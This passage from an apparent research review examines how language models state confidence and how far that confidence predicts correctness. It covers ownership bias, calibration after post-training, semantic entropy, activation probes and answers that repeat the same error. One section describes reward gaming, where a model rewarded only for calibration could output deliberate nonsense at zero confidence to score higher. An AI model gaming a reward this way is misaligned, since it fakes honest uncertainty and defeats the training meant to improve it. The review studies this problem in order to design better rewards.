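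Faulty processing can distort results even more. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, collected 24,000 answers from four models and found correlations between confidence and correctness of only 0.01 to 0.18, which would make stated confidence nearly useless for finding errors. But these correlations are not good evidence, because other results in the paper show that something must have gone wrong in reading or grading the replies. Kimi K2 is reported to have got 6.6% right on a multiple-choice test where guessing should give about 25%. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence is reported to have averaged 86 with a standard deviation of 41, but scores between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 35.

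A single average also hides differences between subjects. In Nel's test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.193 on 83 sports questions and 0.357 on 19 questions in the category "Mentions". The second figure is uncertain because there were so few questions, but a user who relied on the overall score of 0.227 could be badly misled about that category. Averages can hide differences between languages too. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports ECE and AUROC separately for each African language it tests and compares them with results on hard English questions, so that a difference in difficulty is less likely to be mistaken for a difference between languages. Confidence Bench and all six of Michael and colleagues' question sets are entirely in English.

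## Experiments on what moves stated confidence

Benchmarks measure how often a model is right when it states 90% confidence, but they don't show why it stated 90% rather than 60%. To find the cause, researchers change one thing at a time: who appears to have given the answer, what the model must do with it afterwards, or how the developer trained the model.

### The same answer from the model or from the user

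Software passes a chat to the model as one text, with markers separating the user's messages from the model's replies, so a researcher can put any answer in either. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They inserted each of the four options, either as the model's reply or in the user's message, and asked how confident the model was in that option. The model had to give a percentage, choose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", or say whether the option was correct, in which case the probability of "true" served as the score.

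Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave an option higher scores when it appeared in their own reply. The difference averaged 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. It varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The effect also appeared on school mathematics and on questions without listed options.

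Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They think a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right, since otherwise it would have given a different one. That inference is reasonable when the model chose the answer, but here the researchers wrote the replies, and three of the four options were wrong. The wording of the question also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the answer's position from that of the word "your". It also doesn't show that ownership bias is stronger than sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because the user's message presented the option as part of the question and not as the user's opinion.

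The finding suggests that calibration could be improved simply by pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the form of the question. But anything that lowers scores tends to improve calibration on this test. Exactly one of the four options is right, so their scores should total 100%. The average totals were between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the model's own reply, and between 135% and 243% when it was in a user message. Subtracting a constant from every score would also have improved calibration here, without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. The study measured ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, none of which isolates discrimination. On easy questions, where many models are already underconfident, pasting the answer into a user message could make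 calibration worse.

### Does the number predict correctness or commitment?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapts a design from rodent experiments in which an animal makes a choice, then either waits for its reward or gives up and starts again. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no information about the next step. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know".

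This makes it possible to test how well each confidence score predicts whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it. Kumaran computed an AUROC for each outcome and subtracted the correctness AUROC from the commitment AUROC. A positive gap means that the score predicts commitment better than correctness. The table covers four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, that answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning.

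| Score | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Stated confidence, ten labelled levels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |

Stated confidence was mediocre at predicting whether an answer was right and much better at predicting what the model would do. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

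The gap alone proves little, as Kumaran acknowledges. Suppose a model states 90% for half of its answers and 50% for the rest, is right exactly that often, and withholds every answer it rated at 50%. Its confidence is a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness, yet it predicts the decision to withhold with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, because half of the withheld answers were right. This 0.26 gap is as large as any that Kumaran found with the labelled scale.

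In a second, more informative test, Kumaran fitted a line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, then kept only the part of stated confidence that the line couldn't account for. If stated confidence were just a noisy copy of the evidence in the token probabilities, this remainder would be noise and would predict nothing. For the labelled scale, it still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). Conversely, the part of token probability that stated confidence couldn't account for predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

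This test assumes that token probabilities capture nearly all the information a model has about whether its answer is correct. That is plausible for a model that answers immediately, but a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final letter, so the letter's probability reflects little of any uncertainty earlier in the reasoning. In four of seven comparisons with reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did. The gap persisted in these models, with a median of 0.16 across 16 combinations of model and question set, but it is harder to interpret without a good measure of the evidence.

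Kumaran also probed the activations of Gemma 4 31B. A probe on the activations just after the model answered, before it was told that it could withhold the answer, predicted whether it would do so with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Before the model answered, the probe for the decision reached at most 0.68, so most of the signal appeared with the answer. Kumaran then isolated a direction in the activations associated with stated confidence but not with token probability. Pushing the activations toward low confidence along this direction made the model withhold more answers.

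Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is mainly a readout of the model's readiness to commit. The results also fit a less dramatic account, in which the model forms a single estimate of whether its answer is right, uses it both to state its confidence and to decide whether to commit, and is often mistaken. Kumaran accepts that an estimate can be wrong and still count as confidence. Under either account, high stated confidence is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is correct.

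### One inferred belief behind many decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report more favourable results for stated probabilities. They presented nine models with 500 cases in each of three fields: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each case, they sent 16 separate prompts. They asked for a numerical probability in one, a rating of how likely the event was in two, and a decision in the other 13.

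Most of the decisions came in sets, and all the decisions in a set called for the same choice. One prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is above 20%. Another might state that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a third might offer a bet that wins four points or loses one. Someone who wants the best average result should act above 20% in all three.

Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one hidden number per case, z, could account for all the replies. For decisions, they assumed

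log-odds(the model acts) = α + β × log-odds(z)

where α and β are fixed for each prompt and β is positive, so a higher z always makes action more likely. They inferred z from some of a model's replies and used it to predict the others. In the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. Smolin and Wilder interpret z as a degree of belief, while leaving open whether a language model has beliefs in any deeper sense.

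They next inferred z from the stated probability alone. In the best models, this kept more than 90% of the predictive power above chance. For example, if all the other replies together ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability would order at least 86% correctly. It did worse in weaker models. Their decisions also depended on the framing, and many needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet.

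The 90% figure doesn't involve correctness. A model that misjudged every patient, but acted consistently on its misjudgments, could score 100%.

Stated confidence can also change from one run of the model to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several different lines of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A user who sees 70% might have seen a noticeably different number if the model had reasoned differently.

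The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Both found that a model's stated confidence predicts what it does, but only Kumaran compared this with how well it predicts the truth. Kumaran's models rated an answer they had just given, which could introduce ownership bias, whereas Smolin and Wilder's judged an event in the world. Kumaran's models also had to set their own confidence threshold, whereas most of Smolin and Wilder's prompts specified one. The studies used different sets of models, although both included Gemma 3 27B.

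Kumaran found a component of stated confidence that predicts decisions but not correctness, which suggests that two quantities are involved. Smolin and Wilder's result appears to conflict with this, because adding a second hidden number to their statistical model brought no detectable improvement. But their result doesn't rule out Kumaran's component, because they used only what the language models wrote, not their token probabilities. If something unrelated to the evidence raises both the stated probability and the willingness to act, their method counts it as part of a single belief.

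### Why models guess

Most users don't ask for a confidence score, and models seldom express uncertainty unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), only 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right answers, and hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56 for detecting errors. Some of the questions left out information needed to identify what they were about. When models answered these anyway, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

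*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The argument builds on a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) about facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays.

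Suppose 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthdays from the same source would belong to people the text had not mentioned before. A model that imitates the source faithfully will state birthdays for such people too, and it can only guess the date. The 2025 version of the theorem allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

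error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered only once, and w is the number of possible wrong answers, 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It considers the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/w, and is the difference between how often they appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. With s = 0.2 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. With the same s and a million examples, this minimum falls to 0.08 − δ.

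Calibration in the theorem means that the model produces certain kinds of text about as often as they occur in its training data. This is a property of p(y | x), the probability of writing an answer, so the theorem does not imply that well-calibrated confidence scores cause errors. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday would avoid the errors and have a large δ. It could also state a confidence of 1 in 365 in its guess and be perfectly calibrated in the sense that matters to a reader.

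Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests score that the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance below an answer containing errors.

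They propose stating a threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the deduction is three points (the paper prints two, but its own formula gives three). A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2. Because the question states the threshold, a model doesn't have to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be. Comparing its error rates at several thresholds would also show whether it adjusts its caution correctly.

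This calculation shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of models' guessing the tests cause. Developers also train on human ratings, which can penalise errors or reward a confident tone. The calculation also doesn't explain why a model writes 95% instead of 60% when asked for its confidence, because right-or-wrong grading doesn't count that number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier evidence of a more direct cause, which is that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often give higher scores to responses that sound confident, whether or not they are right. Kumaran likewise suspects that post-training may shape how cautious a model sounds without tying its caution to correctness, though the abstention experiments didn't test this.

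### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Newer work helps explain both the initial calibration and its decline.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, start from the loss that pretraining minimises, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text. Suppose that on certain questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its most probable answer, counting all wordings of that answer, and that this answer is right 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this split averages 0.696. Lowering the model's probability to 60% would reduce that average to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no easy improvement of this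 kind remains. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, and support the assumption with experiments.

The model can make the adjustment only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer. This is easy when the question asks for a capital city but hard when it requires a long calculation. The explanation also applies only to training that uses this kind of loss. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected good calibration in pretrained models that answer directly, but not necessarily after reinforcement learning or when a model reasons first.

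They tested this in more than 650 experiments, sampling 50 answers to each question and using the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with less than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. When pretrained models reasoned through school mathematics problems, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many of the 50 attempts gave other answers.

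Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps to show which training stage harms calibration. The version trained further to imitate example conversations, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, stayed fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse after that version also went through preference training, which raises the probability of the response a rater preferred and lowers that of the rejected one.

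Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effects of post-training and chat format in their six models, using the probabilities of the letters A to D as confidence scores. Post-training raised average accuracy from 68% to 72% and average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding chat markers raised ECE further, to 0.22. These ECEs cover all four options, so they aren't comparable with an ECE for chosen answers alone. When the models had to write a percentage for each option, average ECE was 0.39 before post-training and 0.61 after it, in chat format. The good calibration of pretrained models' token probabilities therefore doesn't extend to the percentages they write.

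Training after pretraining can also weaken a model's ability to produce outcomes at requested rates. Hu and colleagues point out that a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure but doesn't produce "heads" in 70% of its runs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the distance between the requested and produced probabilities at each stage of training of the open OLMo-2 model, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The distance grew from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after imitation of examples, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Imitation alone increased the distance here, although it had left Mistral-7B's calibration on factual questions largely intact. Training can evidently damage a model's ability to produce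 a requested mixture of outcomes without much affecting its ability to be right as often as its probabilities imply.

Developers train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-8B, rewarding only correct answers. On competition mathematics, the model's accuracy and confidence both rose, but confidence rose even on wrong answers, and a measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. The increase is modest and comes from a single small competition, but one would expect overconfidence to rise under a reward that ignores confidence.

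### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also include confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier penalty for a single answer. A right answer with a confidence of 1 earns 1 point, a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 loses a point, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing.

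If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Without the reward for correctness, an answer given with 60% confidence and a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average, while deliberate nonsense given with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, the highest possible score. Damani and colleagues warn that methods which reward calibration alone can produce this behaviour, particularly in larger models.

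If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so a nonsense answer would still score higher, even though correct answers earn a full point. The penalty has to be proper and also small enough, compared with the point for a correct answer, that trying to answer correctly is always worthwhile.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, but they had sometimes removed the ones needed to answer it. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets, from trivia to graduate-level science.

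| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

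After training for correctness alone, the model's ECE equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, the same result as stating 100% confidence every time. Training with the combined reward removed nearly all of this calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The comparison with the second row is somewhat unfair, because that model had no training in stating confidence. The classifier in the third row is a fairer comparison, since it was trained on marked answers. It did nearly as well as the combined-reward model on familiar questions but was clearly worse at ranking answers to unfamiliar ones.

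Training on mathematics gave similar results. ECE was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the reward for correctness, and accuracy was practically the same. On unfamiliar subjects, ECE was 0.25 with the combined reward and 0.49 with the reward for correctness. A variant that first imitated 500 example analyses of uncertainty lowered this to 0.18, but its accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also found that existing ways of improving calibration lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, so the small drop in accuracy in Damani and colleagues' main experiment may not be typical.

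Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.37, which fell to 0.34 when it was asked to analyse its uncertainty. The model trained with the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

### Confidence as a training target

A confidence score can remain a good measure after it becomes a training target if the reward compares it with the correct answers. The model can then increase its reward only by stating its confidence more accurately or by answering better. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the score was more informative after training, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.69 on questions the model had not trained on.

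The warning does apply when the reward depends on the score alone. A model rewarded for stating high confidence would learn to write 100%. A model rewarded for giving a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 100% could answer 50% to everything, which would be perfectly coherent but wouldn't help distinguish true claims from false ones.

Even a reward based on the correct answers ties confidence to the grader's verdict, which can be wrong. In the question-answering experiment, the software accepted an answer only if it matched the stored one exactly. A well-trained model would therefore learn to state low confidence in a correct answer that it expects to be worded differently from the stored one. If a grader tends to accept long or fluent wrong answers, the same training would teach the model to state high confidence in them, and a test with the same grader would not reveal the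 problem. The trained score needs testing on new questions with an independent grader.

Calibration also transferred less well than discrimination. On the unfamiliar question sets, average ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, while AUROC hardly changed, at 0.68 compared with 0.69. Someone deciding which answers to check first could use the scores as they are, but anyone who needs probabilities would have to recalibrate them. Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar questions the model's confidence in several mutually exclusive answers often totalled more than 100%.

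## Agreement among repeated answers and token probabilities

Many models tend to report 95% confidence whatever the question. Scores based on token probabilities or on agreement among repeated answers avoid this problem, but they are computed without checking the answers against the facts.

### From token probabilities to groups of meaning

The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital might answer "Canberra", a single token with probability 0.45, or "The capital of Australia is Canberra", six tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.95, 0.95, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90. The sums are −0.80 and −0.93, which favours the short answer. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −0.80 and −0.16, which strongly favours the long answer, although both make the same claim.

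Adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens gives longer answers lower scores, while averaging them lets easily predicted words outweigh the one word that could be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues use the average and say that it has worked in some experiments but has little theoretical justification. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the whole literature on uncertainty in language models as "still largely heuristic".

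Sampling avoids the problem of length if the software can tell which answers agree. Suppose ten runs name Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, in various wordings. The majority share is 0.7. Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c) = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

P(c) is the share of answers in group c. The result is 0 when all ten answers mean the same and 2.30 when all ten differ. In the full version, P(c) is the total probability of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the probabilities of all groups sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting answers works about as well, and it requires only the text of the answers.

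Both numbers depend on the grouping:

| How the software groups the ten answers | Group sizes | Majority share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Splits Canberra by wording | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| Merges Sydney with Canberra | 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Keeps every answer separate | ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Splitting compatible answers into different groups makes a fairly steady model look erratic. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which a model gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as 1998 in some runs and 1 October 1998 in others. The year doesn't imply the day, so the software put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Merging conflicting answers is more dangerous because it hides disagreement. It can happen when the software compares wording, since "The capital of Australia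 is Sydney" differs from the right answer by one word.

The score also depends on how randomly the software picks each token. If it always picked the most probable one, ten runs would normally be identical and every answer would score 1.0.

Automatic comparisons of meaning also differ from people's. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, had three small models answer 100 prompts ten times each. They asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, and averaged the ratings into a consistency score for each answer and each prompt. None of the automatic measures they tested, including semantic entropy, came very close to the human scores. The match was worse on prompts from real chatbot users than on questions about short stories. A combination of token-level scores did as well as the best sampling method, without needing repeated answers.

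Wu and colleagues argue that consistency is a separate property from accuracy and may or may not predict it. That seems right, and consistency matters to anyone who wants the same advice when they ask again. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the human ratings would predict errors better than the automatic ones.

### Semantic entropy against other scores

Semantic entropy became well known through Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 experiments with Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, its AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers, 0.698 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Semantic entropy also beat the alternatives in a smaller test, in which Farquhar and colleagues broke biographies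 written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, had software write questions to which each claim would be the answer, and compared GPT-4's repeated answers.

The researchers removed the source passages from the reading questions to make them harder. This probably produced many arbitrary guesses, the kind of error semantic entropy is meant to find.

Later results vary much more. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that for Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 on trivia, compared with 0.664 for sequence probability. On medical questions, where the model was right only 22% of the time, the two were nearly equal at 0.688 and 0.690. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that for Qwen3-1.7B, semantic entropy had no advantage over average token probability even on trivia (0.699 compared with 0.710), while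 stated confidence scored 0.577. The two methods that did best in that paper, averaged over seven measures and several models, score how similar each pair of sampled answers is instead of sorting the answers into groups.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 16 methods on 17 datasets. The table shows the methods' AUROCs, averaged over four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

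| Score | Question answering | School mathematics | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Token probability | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Shared wording among samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Contradiction by other samples | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
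| Classifier on internal activity | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Semantic entropy did badly here, and its grouping step may be the reason. All the sampling methods used the same five samples, and even a crude comparison of wording reached 0.74 on mathematics. The models wrote out their reasoning for these problems, so two solutions that reach the same number by different steps may not imply each other and could end up in separate groups.

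None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the full comparison is below 0.50, which is odd because many are close to chance. If the software reversed any ranking that came out backwards, the weakest scores look better than they are.

For models that take images as well as text, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result much closer to the original one. Across 12 models on a test with long answers, the methods that sample answers and compare their meaning had the highest AUROCs, while stated confidence was near chance. Ten extra samples took about eleven times as much computing as a single answer.

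Answers that are numbers or letters are easy to group. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) computed the entropy of five repeated answers to each of 130 prompts for four commercial models. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that this simple measure matches semantic entropy, which is unsurprising because the two calculations are nearly the same for such answers.

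Their AUROC was 0.68 for school mathematics, 0.66 for multiple-choice questions and 0.96 for instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The last figure is misleading because, for these instructions, the software recorded only whether each sample had obeyed and computed the entropy from those verdicts, the same ones the score was supposed to predict.

Multiple-choice questions also limit what any such score can achieve, because a lucky guess looks the same as knowledge. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates the limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If a is its accuracy and c the chance of guessing right, it knows a fraction K of the answers, and

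K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

highest AUROC = K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

A confidence score can rank all the known answers above the wrong ones, but it can only tie the lucky guesses with them. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. By this calculation, 18% of its answers came from knowledge, more than half of its right answers were luck, and no confidence score could exceed 0.735. Sampling agreement reached 0.605, which is still mediocre but closer to the maximum than it first appears.

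Stated confidence is usually among the weakest of these scores, and no alternative is best in every setting. Most of the evidence comes from models that are small by 2026 standards, because researchers usually need an open model to see token probabilities and internal activity.

### Classifiers on internal activity

A classifier trained on marked answers did best or nearly best in every column of the OpenHalDet table. It uses the activations the model produces while writing the answer, so it needs no extra samples. However, OpenHalDet trained the classifier on 60% of each dataset and tested it on other questions from the same dataset, so these results are for familiar material. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the classifier performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, and they regard such a difference as usual once a system is in use.

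Some published results are much higher. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, where sampling methods did no better than chance. The HaluEval-QA result is weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect a model's own mistakes, because the dataset supplies ready-made false answers and the classifier may learn to recognise how they are written. Rerunning the question would produce the same samples whether the supplied answer was true or false, which would explain why the sampling methods failed.

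### Answer length as a confounder

Sequence probability falls with length, so it can look like a better or worse indicator of correctness than it is if length also affects the grader. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 70 of each are right. A score that only ranks short answers above long ones contains no information about correctness here, and its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader compares each answer with a short reference text and wrongly rejects half of the right long answers. It counts 70 short answers and 35 long ones as right, and the AUROC rises to 0.68.

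*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* found this effect in practice, using eight scores, seven graders, four models and four datasets. When the grader counted shared words or measured similarity of meaning, the length of an answer did about as well as several purpose-built confidence scores. When language models judged correctness, length came last. The language-model graders agreed most closely with people who marked 450 of the answers. But a language-model grader can introduce its own bias, particularly if the same model also supplies the confidence score.

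Length can also be a real sign of difficulty. Althoubi graded answers by exact match with the correct number or letter, so a wordy solution lost no marks for its length, but shorter responses were still more often right. As a score, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. It transferred poorly to datasets other than the one used for fitting, where its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 in all eight models tested.

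Scores that seem unrelated to response length can depend on it too. The number of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's responses predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.474. Anyone proposing a new confidence score should therefore show that it predicts errors better than length does on the same answers.

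### Wrong answers that repeat

The main objection to sampling agreement is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took the model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing.

They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 60 self-consistent errors and 240 others, and a larger one makes 60 of each. The larger model makes fewer errors overall, but the share that repeated sampling can't expose rises from 20% to 50%.

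Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs below are averages over four models and two sets of questions.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
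| Classifier, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Same-set classifier plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agreed. The drop in the other scores is more informative. An error that a model repeats also tends to have a high token probability, and the model's internal activity looks more like it does when the model answers correctly.

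More capable models show the same pattern. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) asked leading models each question from the American law school admission test five times. On the larger of its two question sets, the models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of questions, and when they missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option every time. Taking the majority answer corrected a GPT-5 error on only 18 of 1,037 questions.

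Unanimity can still be good evidence on a test like this, where the models get nearly everything right, but it is weaker evidence on harder questions. Althoubi cites measurements by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is rough because the students on a graduate course who did the runs hadn't logged the exact model versions. Part of the agreement also came from the position of the options rather than their content. When their order changed, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

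Some evidence for repeated errors is weaker than it seems. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing, gave models two versions of the documents behind each question. Models were 3 to 10.7 times more likely to get one version wrong if they got the other wrong. The study concludes that most errors come from stable false beliefs and not chance. But questions that differ in difficulty would produce such ratios even if every error were random. For example, if a model had a 50% chance of error on a tenth of the questions and a 5% chance on the rest, independently each time, it would be 3.8 times more likely to get one version wrong if it got the other wrong. The ratio also doesn't show whether the two wrong answers were the same.

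### Reasoning and repeated errors

Reasoning models differ from other models in many ways, which makes it hard to say whether reasoning itself makes errors more repetitive. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning users can switch on or off, so the parameters stayed the same. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi computed the chance that two of them, picked at random, agree:

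C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and n_a is the number of those that give the particular answer a. If six of eight runs are wrong, with five answering Sydney and one answering Melbourne, C is 20/30, or 0.67.

Reasoning raised this number in all ten comparisons. For the model with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. The increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough data when Althoubi kept only problems that the model often got wrong in both modes, which suggests that it did not arise merely because reasoning left a harder set of problems unsolved. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) also found that wrong answers cluster more in reasoning models, though it compared different models rather than the same model in two modes.

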